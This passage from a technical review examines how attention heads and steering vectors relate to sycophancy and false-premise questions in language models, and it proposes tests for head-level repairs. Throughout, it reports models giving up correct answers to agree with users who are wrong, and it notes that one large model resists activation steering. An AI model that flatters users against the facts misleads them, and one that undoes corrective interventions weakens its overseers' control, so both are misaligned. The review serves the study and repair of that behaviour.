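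Suppose one head lowers the score for objecting by 2 points and another raises it by 1.5. Both would rank highly by the absolute size of their effect. If their effects add up, removing the first raises the score by 2 and removing the second lowers it by 1.5. Removing both raises it by only 0.5, which could make two influential heads look unimportant. Probes don't reliably tell the two heads apart, because a probe could detect the false premise from either head's output.

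Researchers can shortlist heads by size or probe accuracy, but before restraining a head they need to check, in each model, whether removing it makes the model contest more false premises or fewer. Pandey silenced the shared heads in six models. In five, this moved the output scores towards agreement, but in Qwen3-8B it moved them towards disagreement. Qwen3-8B had agreed with every wrong user in the held-out test, and silencing its 25 shared heads cut its agreement rate by 61 percentage points.

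Even within one model, a head's apparent role can depend on which other heads are active. Pandey switched off all of Gemma's heads and then restored the shared ones, starting with the most important. Restoring two was enough to bring agreement with wrong users back to its normal rate of 32%. This result alone would suggest that the shared heads cause agreement, but removing them from the intact model increased it. The test on the intact model is a better guide for repairs, because a model with two working heads can hardly process a question. Still, the opposite results fit Nam and colleagues' finding that a head can help or hurt depending on the others.

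### Whether the right answer appears first and then loses

If later processing overrides a correct answer, that answer should first gain support and then lose it. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its activations at an earlier layer. This shows which answer the model would favour if it stopped at that layer.

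The researchers gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 academic subjects. When the prompt included a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option, the models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates include questions the models would have got wrong anyway, so they overstate how often an opinion displaced a correct answer.

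To follow the answers through the layers, they calculated a decision score for each option x from the logit-lens scores l of all four:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min)

If options A to D score 2, 5, 3 and 1, option C has a decision score of (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The highest-scoring option always gets 1 and the lowest-scoring option gets 0.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer and the user's answer had similar scores in the first ten layers, then separated at around layers 16 to 19 of 32. The model came to favour the user's answer if the user had stated an opinion, and the right answer otherwise. Wang and colleagues describe this as an override of learned knowledge, but they also observe that the right answer never built up a strong lead when the user had stated an opinion. That fits disturbed recall better than a correct answer that forms and is then overridden. The logit lens can't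 rule out an overridden error signal, though, because it detects only information that is already in the form of an answer.

Wang and colleagues also used activation patching to test causation. When they replaced Llama's activations at layer 32 with those from the same question without an opinion, sycophancy dropped by 36%. The reverse swap raised it to 47%. But layer 32 is the last layer, so patching it nearly replaces the answer itself and gives little evidence of where the opinion took effect. They chose that layer because the two runs differed most there, although elsewhere they report that the difference peaks around layer 23.

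Pandey used the logit lens to compare cases where a model gave in to a wrong user with cases where it disagreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the end. Pandey interprets a mid-layer peak as a sign that the model moves towards the right answer before a late override. But if the model had first moved towards the right answer even when it later gave in, the two groups should look similar in the middle layers and separate near the end. A large gap in the middle suggests instead that they had already diverged.

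### Steering heads that attend to the user's doubt

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* tests how Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B respond when a user doubts an answer without offering another. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and the user then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after this challenge.

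The researchers trained a probe on each head to distinguish replies in which the model gave in from those in which it didn't. The most accurate probes were on a few middle-layer heads, which attend mostly to the user's doubt and the model's apology. The researchers then steered the best-scoring heads away from their probe directions for giving in.

| Sycophancy rate on TruthfulQA | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
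|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Steering heads in a random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Steering heads with the probes | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Steering perceptron layers with the probes | 43.9% | 44.4% |

The effect in Llama is substantial, though a random direction produced about a third of the reduction. The effect in Gemma is less certain. The published percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, which would mean Gemma abandoned 35 of 86 correct answers before steering and 31 of 90 after. On MMLU, steering lowered Gemma's rate from 52.0% to 44.4%. It lowered Llama's from 63.9% to 58.8%, but the simple instruction lowered it slightly further, to 58.3%.

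High probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that a layer is a good place to intervene. Probes on Gemma's perceptron layers were up to 97.3% accurate, but steering those layers didn't reduce the model's sycophancy.

The researchers also steered Gemma with a "truthful" direction from earlier work on inference-time intervention. This made both its first and second answers more accurate but didn't reduce how often it abandoned a correct answer. The truthful and sycophantic directions shared only 32% of their top 32 heads and pointed in slightly opposite directions on average, with a cosine of −0.22. An intervention that helps a model recall facts may therefore not stop it from abandoning correct answers when a user disagrees.

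### Which comparison finds which heads

The two studies compared different things, so the overlap of 32% does not necessarily contradict Pandey's 40–87%. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, object that Pandey's search probably found heads related to truth rather than heads that carry the user's opinion. Pandey compared wrong opinions with correct ones. A head that passes on the user's opinion is equally active in both cases, so subtracting the averages cancels most of its activity. The remaining difference mainly reflects whether the opinion is true.

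| Comparison | What it should pick out |
|---|---|
| Wrong opinion and correct opinion (Pandey) | Heads sensitive to whether the opinion is true |
| Opinion and no opinion (Chen and colleagues) | Heads that carry the opinion |
| Giving in and standing firm after a challenge (*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*) | Heads whose output predicts whether the model will give in |
| False year and "XX" (Yuan and colleagues) | Heads through which the year affects recall, perhaps including true years |

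Chen and colleagues therefore compared prompts with and without a user's opinion, using science questions from MMLU and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly without the opinion but got wrong after the user endorsed a wrong option, so their results cover only errors on questions the model could otherwise answer.

They patched activations from the run without an opinion into the run with one, always at the last token, and measured how far the right answer recovered:

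recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_opinion) / (Δ_plain − Δ_opinion)

Δ is the score of the right answer minus the score of the user's answer. If Δ is 4 without the user's opinion, −2 with it and 1 after patching, then patching restores 3 of the 6 points lost, a recovery of 0.5.

Some heads might score well only because they fetch the answer the model is about to give. To identify these, Chen and colleagues added a third prompt that contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so that, for example, the right answer moved from D to B. Heads that fetch answers should matter in both comparisons, while heads that carry an opinion should matter only in the comparison that involves one.

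In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to affect the last token around layer 12, before the model had retrieved any answer. The heads that retrieve the answer were in layer 17 and later. Patching four of the early opinion heads cut sycophancy on the selected questions from 100% to 13.5%. Probes could decode the user's answer from the opinion heads, but they decoded the correct answer poorly. In the later heads, probes decoded the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion and the user's answer when it did.

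This experiment provides the most detailed evidence for the disturbed-recall account, at least for stated opinions. The opinion arrives early and changes which answer the model retrieves, so the model doesn't have to override a correct answer it has already formed. The experiment didn't test for a separate signal that the user is wrong, so Pandey's error-signalling heads could exist alongside these opinion heads.

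Patching from a run without the opinion removes only the part of a head's output that depends on the opinion, so it doesn't show what else ablating the head would disrupt. Chen and colleagues therefore ablated each opinion head and re-ranked the heads by the sum of the model's accuracy with and without an opinion. Removing a single head raised Llama's accuracy under a wrong opinion by up to 44 points and lowered its accuracy without an opinion by at most 6. In the other two models, the opinion was spread across more heads.

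FAITH has the same mismatch, because Yuan and colleagues find heads by patching but restrain them by zeroing. They could re-rank a shortlist of heads by adding the share of false premises the model contests to the share of sound questions it answers correctly. The second share is essential, because a head that carries a user's wrong opinion probably carries correct ones too.

### Probes for truth often miss sycophancy

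Pandey's claim that sycophancy and false statements share a mechanism also has to be consistent with the results in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. There, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements largely failed to detect sycophantic answers in the chat versions of Llama, with an AUROC of only 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion one. In the base versions, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, the AUROC was 0.74 for both sizes. Training a model to be an assistant may therefore separate sycophancy from other falsehoods.

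Pandey replies that ordinary probes pick up details specific to each task, while a difference of means isolates what the tasks share. With only the shared part, a probe trained on sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.83. But in the appendix, Pandey attributes the same 0.83 to a logistic-regression probe on the full residual stream, the kind of probe Pandey blames for the failure. The choice of layer also matters, since a similar test at layer 14 instead of layer 22 gave 0.67.

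A simpler explanation is that the two studies trained their probes to detect different things. Pandey's probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins, and learns whether the user's claim is wrong, whatever the model replies. The probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reads the model's answer and has to detect whether the model changed it to agree with the user. A model could represent a user's claim as false in the usual way but represent its own decision to agree quite differently.

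Pandey's probe is closer to what a false-premise detector needs, because it classifies the user's claim. The best evidence that a model represents the user's error internally comes from Qwen3-8B. A probe trained on this model's activations to separate wrong users from correct ones also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85, even though the model agreed with every wrong user in the held-out test. The activations evidently contained information that the replies didn't show. But silencing the shared heads in this model reduced agreement, so the presence of that information doesn't mean that those heads use it to counter the error.

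*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also gives a reason not to steer with the direction that detects the most kinds of falsehood. The researchers measured how strongly Llama-3.1-8B preferred correct answers to wrong ones of the same type, such as one person's name over another's. Steering with directions specific to one kind of truth increased the log-probability gap between correct and wrong answers by 0.05 on average, while steering with the direction common to all kinds reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small.

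### False premises inside a chain of tasks

All the sycophancy experiments above use openly stated opinions or doubts. *Squish and Release* (Oh and Attie, 2026) tested false premises embedded in work tasks. Oh and Attie wrote 500 chains of prompts, each built on one falsehood, such as the claim that randomised trials are the only valid basis for causal conclusions. The second prompt in a chain, O2, assumes the falsehood in a professional task. Later prompts build on the result, and the fifth, O5, asks for formal litigation documents that treat it as established.

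Oh and Attie tested one model, OLMo-2 7B, and graded each reply as detecting the falsehood, hedging or fully complying. At O5, they replaced the activations at the last token with activations from a prompt that the model had refused or corrected. Patching layers 0 to 23 had no effect in any chain, while patching layers 24 to 31 changed the response in 468 of 500 chains (93.6%). They conclude that the model still detects the falsehood but pressure from the conversation suppresses the signal, which is the override account.

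Several of their figures don't agree with each other:

- The share of chains in which the model complied at O5 is 99.8% in one place, 89.6% in another and about 92.6% in a third. The 89.6% is also the rate at O2, so on that figure compliance didn't rise at all.
- A pilot used 12 chains in which the model had supposedly detected the falsehood at O2, but only 8 have that grade. Patching "restored" detection in 10 of the 12, but 8 of those replies only hedged, which Oh and Attie elsewhere count as a failure.
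- Activations from the same two chains changed 62% of responses in one experiment and 45.4% in another that appears to use the same procedure.
- Their best patch, from a prompt about war crimes, changed 76.6% of responses, but only 63 went from compliance to full detection. The patch that changed 62% achieved 135.

There is also little evidence that the model recognised that most of the premises were false. Oh and Attie never gave it the first prompt in each chain, which asks about the claim directly, and the model detected only 52 of the 500 falsehoods at O2.

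The most useful part of the study is its true-premise control, in which Oh and Attie patched activations from the true versions of the same two O2 prompts into the same O5 prompts. This changed none of the 500 responses, compared with 45.4% for activations from the false versions. Neither the disruption caused by patching nor the topic of the source prompt therefore explains the effect.

Oh and Attie take this as confirmation that the patch carries information about the premise being false. But the model had objected to the false versions and presumably not to the true ones, so the patch could instead carry a general tendency to refuse. The war-crimes prompt supports this reading because it worked despite having nothing to do with randomised trials. The patch's location also supports it, because replacing the last layers at the last token largely determines how the reply begins. A stricter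 control would change the target instead of the source, by patching the refusal activations into chains whose premises are all true. If the model objected to those too, the patch would be no better than steering it to refuse everything.

### From stated opinions to embedded premises

The methods from these studies apply to false premises better than the particular heads do. A stated opinion gives the model a claim to judge, and Pandey's prompts request that judgement with "Am I correct?" The Einstein question asks why he won the prize and only assumes when he won it. A model that reliably detects a wrong opinion might never check the same fact when a question assumes it, so Pandey's results don't rule out undetected errors in false-premise questions.

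A false premise also competes with the truth less directly than the user's wrong option does in the multiple-choice experiments. That option is a possible answer, and the opinion heads only have to make the model more likely to choose it. "1920" isn't a possible answer to "for what reason?", so the model can accept the premise without choosing 1920 over 1921. In Yuan and colleagues' fill-in-the-blank test, the year is the answer, so the test is closer to the sycophancy experiments than the questions people actually ask are.

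Wording matters even when users state their opinions openly. Wang and colleagues found that first-person opinions produced 13.6% more sycophancy on average than third-person ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama, eight of the top ten opinion heads stayed the same when the user described the answer instead of naming it, and also when the opinion came in a second turn. Only four stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" Some of the heads specific to that challenge carried the model's original correct answer, apparently to suppress it. Like a stated opinion, an embedded premise supplies a specific false fact, so some of the opinion heads may carry it too, but nobody seems to have tested this.

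In a fairly simple test, researchers could write each fact as a stated opinion and as an embedded premise, with three versions of each that give the false year, the true year or no year. Comparing the false year with no year should find heads that carry the year, and comparing it with the true year should find heads that respond to the error. Ablating each head in both settings would then show whether the head makes the model contest more false premises or fewer, and how it affects answers to questions without a false premise. Until someone runs this test, heads found with "Am I correct?" are only candidates for a false-premise repair, and some may be heads that a repair should leave alone.

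## Testing whether the repair holds

A head intervention needs a separate test for each way it can fail. It may work on the questions used to develop it but fail when the wording or the facts change, or when the developer releases a larger or retrained model. It may also spoil answers to questions without false premises or make the model worse at unrelated tasks.

### New phrasings

FAITH's main results don't show whether the repair works on new phrasings, because Yuan and colleagues located the heads separately for each question template. They also don't mention holding back any questions for the final test, so they may have scored the repair on the same questions they used to choose the heads.

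In another experiment, which varied the wording, the researchers located heads on one template at a time, then restrained those heads on all four Movie templates. In this table, X is a film or a person and Y is a prize with the wrong year. The last two columns show the 13B model's results on the two templates that put the year before the title.

| Heads found on | 7B, average | 13B, average | 13B, "What was the [year] film X about?" | 13B, "Who are the main characters in the [year] film X?" |
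|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.5% | 24.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Random heads | 46.2% | 23.9% | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| **Movie questions** | | | | |
| Why was the film X released in [year]? | 76.9% | 50.0% | 20.3% | 13.2% |
| What was the film X released in [year] describing about? | 78.3% | 45.1% | 11.7% | 10.2% |
| What was the [year] film X about? | 64.8% | 62.5% | 49.7% | 46.5% |
| Who are the main characters in the [year] film X? | 76.6% | 54.0% | 28.8% | 23.8% |
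| **Prize questions** | | | | |
| For what specific contribution was X awarded Y? | 77.3% | 38.2% | 12.1% | 8.6% |
| X was awarded Y for what specific reason? | 77.3% | 40.3% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Y was awarded to X for what specific reason? | 77.2% | 42.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| Why was X awarded the Y? | 76.6% | 63.0% | 51.2% | 42.4% |

In the 7B model, new wording usually made little difference. Heads from three of the four Movie templates averaged 77–78%, about the same as when each template used its own heads. But heads from the fourth, "What was the [year] film X about?", scored only 43.3% on the question about main characters, compared with 70.5% for that question's own heads. Both templates put the year in the same place, so similar wording doesn't guarantee that a repair will transfer.

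The 13B model was less consistent. On the question about main characters, it scored 23.8% when the restrained heads were found using that same question, but 46.5% when they were found using "What was the [year] film X about?" So the first search missed a much better set of heads for its own questions. This is a risk of scoring heads one at a time and then restraining 15 of them together.

A fair test would locate heads using all but one template, score the repair on the held-out template, and repeat this for each template. It should report the worst score as well as the average.

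### New facts

The Prize rows test new facts and new wording together. In the 7B model, heads found using prize questions scored about 77% on film questions, compared with 46% for randomly chosen heads.

Part of the reason is that the two searches found the same heads. The heads found using "Why was X awarded the Y?" and those found using the film question about main characters gave the same accuracy, to two decimal places, on all four Movie templates. Two different sets of five heads would be very unlikely to match so exactly over 4,004 questions.

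In the 13B model, attention heads found on prize questions averaged from 38% to 63% on film questions. Those found with "X was awarded Y for what specific reason?" averaged 40.3%, but their scores varied widely by template. They scored 79.4% and 77.1% on the two film templates that contain "released in", and 2.7% and 2.1% on the other two, about the same as with no intervention.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is "relatively general". Their 7B results support this for questions about years. The 13B results, in an appendix, support it only for the "released in" wording, since three of the four sets of Prize heads brought little improvement on the other two templates.

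Even the 7B result covers a narrow range of falsehoods, because the error in both datasets is a wrong year. A head that helps process digits could transfer from prizes to films and still do nothing about a wrong person, place or cause. A stronger test would use questions with those errors, such as Zhu and colleagues' questions about art, and also check transfer from films to prizes.

### Larger models

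Yuan and colleagues tested no models with more than 13 billion parameters. Removing a few heads may have less effect in a larger model, either because other components already carry the same information (redundancy) or because they change their output to make up for part of the loss (self-repair).

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one attention layer's output with the output that layer produced on a different prompt, then measured how much every later layer added to the score of the model's top answer.

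After one attention layer was replaced, a later attention layer often added more to the top answer's score than before. Late perceptron layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. Together, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score when the replaced layer was in the middle of the network.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate for single heads, across several model families and sizes. They measured the effect as:

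self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's score after the head's removal, and ΔDE is the change in what the head adds directly to that score. If a head directly adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, in which case removing the head improved the prediction.

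Perhaps 30% of this compensation comes from rescaling. A model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size before it scores the possible next tokens. Removing a head tends to shrink the vector, so the division leaves everything else larger. For one head in a small model, zeroing had this effect on all the tokens where the head mattered most. FAITH also works by zeroing, so some of its effect could come from rescaling.

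These experiments mostly concern heads that help the model. If other components also compensate for harmful heads, a false year could regain some of its influence after FAITH constrains the heads that spread it. Yuan and colleagues' influence score freezes the other heads, so only a test on the model's full replies can detect this.

Pandey provides the best evidence on size, although it concerns sycophancy. Replacing the shared heads' outputs with their averages had a clear effect in Mistral-7B and in Gemma-2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It had little effect on how often two 70-billion-parameter Llama models agreed with wrong users, but other interventions still worked:

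| Intervention | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Average out the shared heads: rise in agreement | 3.5 points | 3 points |
| Remove the sycophancy direction from the residual stream: rise in agreement | 10.5 points | 27 points |
| Patch the shared heads from a run with a correct user: share of the score gap restored | 13.1% | 13.2% |
| Patch random heads instead | 0.7% | −3.4% |

Pandey attributes the result to redundancy. For Llama-3.3, Pandey also suggests that the model agreed with wrong users too rarely, only 3.5% of the time, for the rate to change much. But the rate could still rise a lot, and removing the sycophancy direction raised it by 27 points.

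The number of heads may matter too. Pandey averaged out 57 heads in Llama-3.1-70B, about 1.1% of the model's heads, whereas the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B are 6.3% of its heads. How the heads are removed also matters. Zeroing the shared heads in Llama-3.3-70B moved its output scores towards agreement by 4.60, compared with 0.17 for other heads with equally large output weights. The Llama-3.1-70B result therefore doesn't mean that the heads have no role. Because both 70B models are from the Llama family, the difference may not be due to size alone.

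A large model may also undo an intervention while it writes. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics, such as body positions in an answer about probability. In 3.8% of replies, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. McKenzie and colleagues can't tell whether the difference is due to size, architecture or training, but they warn that the same resistance could interfere with useful steering. A false-premise repair is less likely to trigger this resistance, since the repair shouldn't push the reply off topic.

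For a larger model, researchers should therefore repeat the search for heads, try several set sizes and compare zeroing with averaging. A search of recent preprints found no replication of FAITH on any model newer than Llama 2, though one may exist elsewhere. Tests of a rival method, DoLa, show why replication matters. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa and two other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

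### Retrained models

Developers often retrain a model without changing its architecture. The old heads still exist, but their roles may have changed.

Meta built Llama-3.3-70B from the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B and updated only the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Pandey found that agreement with wrong users fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. The overlap between the top attention heads for sycophancy and those for judging true and false statements changed much less, from 57 of 72 heads to 51. Pandey concludes that the update changed the model's behaviour but left the underlying mechanism in place.

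The overlap figures compare two tasks within each version of the model, so they don't show that the same heads kept their roles from one version to the next. Some of the 51 heads in the newer model could be different from the 57 in the older one. A repair that restrains particular heads requires comparing the two sets directly.

Pandey also trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one of two replies to the same prompt. In the 1,000 training pairs, the preferred reply disagreed with users who were wrong and agreed with those who were right, so the models couldn't do well by always disagreeing. As a control, a sham version used the same prompts with the preferred reply chosen at random. Pandey then tested whether a probe trained to detect wrong users could also detect false statements.

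| | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong users, before training | 28% | 52% |
| Agreed with wrong users, after training | 2% | 28% |
| Probe's AUROC, before training | 0.844 | 0.674 |
| Probe's AUROC, after training | 0.836 | 0.648 |
| Probe's AUROC, after sham training | 0.843 | 0.676 |

Training changed the models' behaviour a lot but changed the probe's AUROC by less than 0.03, so the internal signal was evidently still readable. But the training adjusted only small add-on matrices in the attention layers, and a developer's full retraining could change more.

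An old intervention may also work differently after training, even if the signal is still readable. Before the DPO training, removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral-7B had the side effect of slightly widening the gap between the model's responses to true and false statements. After the training, removing it narrowed the gap by 18%.

After any model update, researchers should test the old repair on the new model and repeat the search for attention heads. They should also test the new model without the repair, because training may have already solved most of the problem. If the new model accepts only 5% of false premises, a repair can improve that rate by at most 5 percentage points, but it can still do as much harm as before on questions with true premises.

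### Why steering can fail on individual questions

A repair that adds a steering vector can also work on average while having the opposite of the intended effect on many questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to compute a vector. All seven shifted behaviour in the right direction on average, but the effects varied widely and often went the wrong way on individual prompts.

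*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) examined why steering is unreliable in Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each steering vector was the average difference between pairs of activations, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite. For example, differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which is close to both, while differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3) average to (1, 0), which matches neither well. Steering worked better, and backfired on fewer prompts, when the differences pointed in similar directions. It also worked better when the activations showing the behaviour overlapped less with those showing its opposite along the steering direction.

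Newer models show a similar pattern. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama models on 38 datasets, five of them about truthfulness. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here μ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances within the groups. If the averages are 5 apart and each group has a variance of 10, the ratio is 25/20 = 1.25. If each variance is 50, the ratio falls to 0.25. Across models, datasets and layers, the ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the model's preferred answer.

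Researchers could calculate this ratio from a false-premise probe's training data before steering with it. A low value would suggest that steering might fail, though a high one wouldn't guarantee success. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice questions, and they point out that a correlation doesn't establish that better separation makes steering work.

FAITH removes outputs instead of adding a vector, so this ratio doesn't apply to it directly, but its averages could also hide answers that got worse. Its rise from 46.5% to 77.7% could mean that 31.2% of answers improved and none got worse, or that 41.2% improved and 10% got worse. Researchers should report both the share of answers that improved and the share that got worse.

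*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested internal interventions on more demanding tasks, including tool use and mathematical reasoning, in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. No method was consistently best. Inference-time intervention, which shifts the outputs of selected attention heads, raised Qwen3-8B's score on a maths test from 81.4% to 83.2% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 48.6% to 47.5%. A plain instruction got models to follow a simple format, such as writing in lowercase, 90–96% of the time, compared with 28–39% for the best internal method for each model.

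The benchmark doesn't cover false premises. The CREPE pilot did, and in it a plain instruction made both models dispute most questions that had no false premise.

### Sound questions

Researchers still need to test FAITH on questions that match the false-premise ones but have true premises. When a question gives the correct year, they should count replies that dispute the year, and also replies that accept it but answer the rest of the question worse than before the intervention.

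The test needs a fairly large sample of sound questions, because even a low rate of harm matters when most questions are sound. If the repair worsens none of the answers to n sound questions, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 sound questions if no answers get worse, and more if any do.

### Other abilities

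In tests so far, these interventions have had little effect on general ability. The repair for image questions barely changed scores on two general benchmarks. When Pandey zeroed the shared heads in Qwen2.5-32B, the model's accuracy on factual judgements fell only from 68.5% to 67.5%.

Standard benchmarks may miss what a repair changes. *SteeringSafety*, a 2025 benchmark of side effects, reports that steering against hallucination usually had few side effects, but one form of it caused large swings in measures of implicit bias and political views in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. No kind of steering affected reasoning by as much as 2%, so a reasoning test alone would not have detected these swings.

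*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a more systematic check. It first finds how strongly each behaviour can be steered before the text degrades, then uses a separate language model to score every reply on 67 behaviours. A shorter list for testing a false-premise repair should include sycophancy, refusals and reply length. Reply length is included because *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) suggests that suppressing heads indiscriminately across layers shortens replies.

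FAITH also needs testing on dates and numbers. If the heads it restrains help the model assemble a year from separate digits, the model could get worse at ordering events or working out someone's age, even if its general scores stay the same.

### An acceptance test for a proposed repair

Before testing a repair, researchers should fix the heads, the way of restraining them, and the largest acceptable loss on other abilities. They should also decide how much worse it is to spoil a sound answer than to miss a false premise. The test then has four steps:

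1. Collect false-premise and sound questions with facts and phrasings that played no part in choosing the heads. Keep only facts that the model can state.
2. Run the original and repaired models on every question. Count a reply to a false-premise question as right if it correctly identifies the error, and a reply to a sound question as right if it answers properly without disputing the premise.
3. Do the same with random heads from the same layers, and with an instruction to check premises in place of the repair.
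4. Calculate the net benefit at the rate of false premises expected in real use.

If w is the cost of spoiling a sound answer relative to the value of correcting a false premise, the net benefit is:

net benefit = extra false premises corrected − w × sound answers lost

Here are invented results for 1,000 questions, a quarter of which have false premises, as in CREPE:

| | Questions | Right before | Newly right | Newly wrong | Right after |
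|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 250 | 60 | 100 | 10 | 150 |
| Sound | 750 | 690 | 15 | 75 | 630 |

The repair raises accuracy on false premises from 24% to 60% but lowers accuracy on sound questions from 92% to 84%. It corrects 90 more false premises and gets 60 more sound questions wrong. If both count equally, the net benefit is 30 questions, with a margin of error of about 25, so the repair narrowly passes. If getting a sound question wrong counts twice as much, the net benefit is 90 − 120 = −30, and the repair fails.

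It also fails if false premises are rarer. At the 13% rate found in real chatbot conversations, the same changes in accuracy would correct about 47 more false premises per 1,000 questions but lose about 70 sound answers.

The same reasoning gives a limit on how much harm a repair can do before it stops being worthwhile. If π is the share of questions with false premises, g the gain in accuracy on those questions and h the loss on sound ones, the repair helps only if:

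h < πg / (w(1 − π))

FAITH raised the 7B model's score on Movie questions with false premises by 31.2 points. If a quarter of all questions had false premises and every error counted equally, a 10.4-point loss on questions with true premises would cancel this gain. If only 13% had false premises, a 4.7-point loss would cancel it.

A repair that fails this test might pass if a probe decides when to use it. Suppose a probe flags 80% of false-premise questions and 20% of sound ones, and the hypothetical repair works equally well on flagged and unflagged questions. At the 13% rate, using the repair only on flagged questions would correct about 37 more false premises and lose about 14 sound answers, for a net gain of 23 instead of a net loss of 23.
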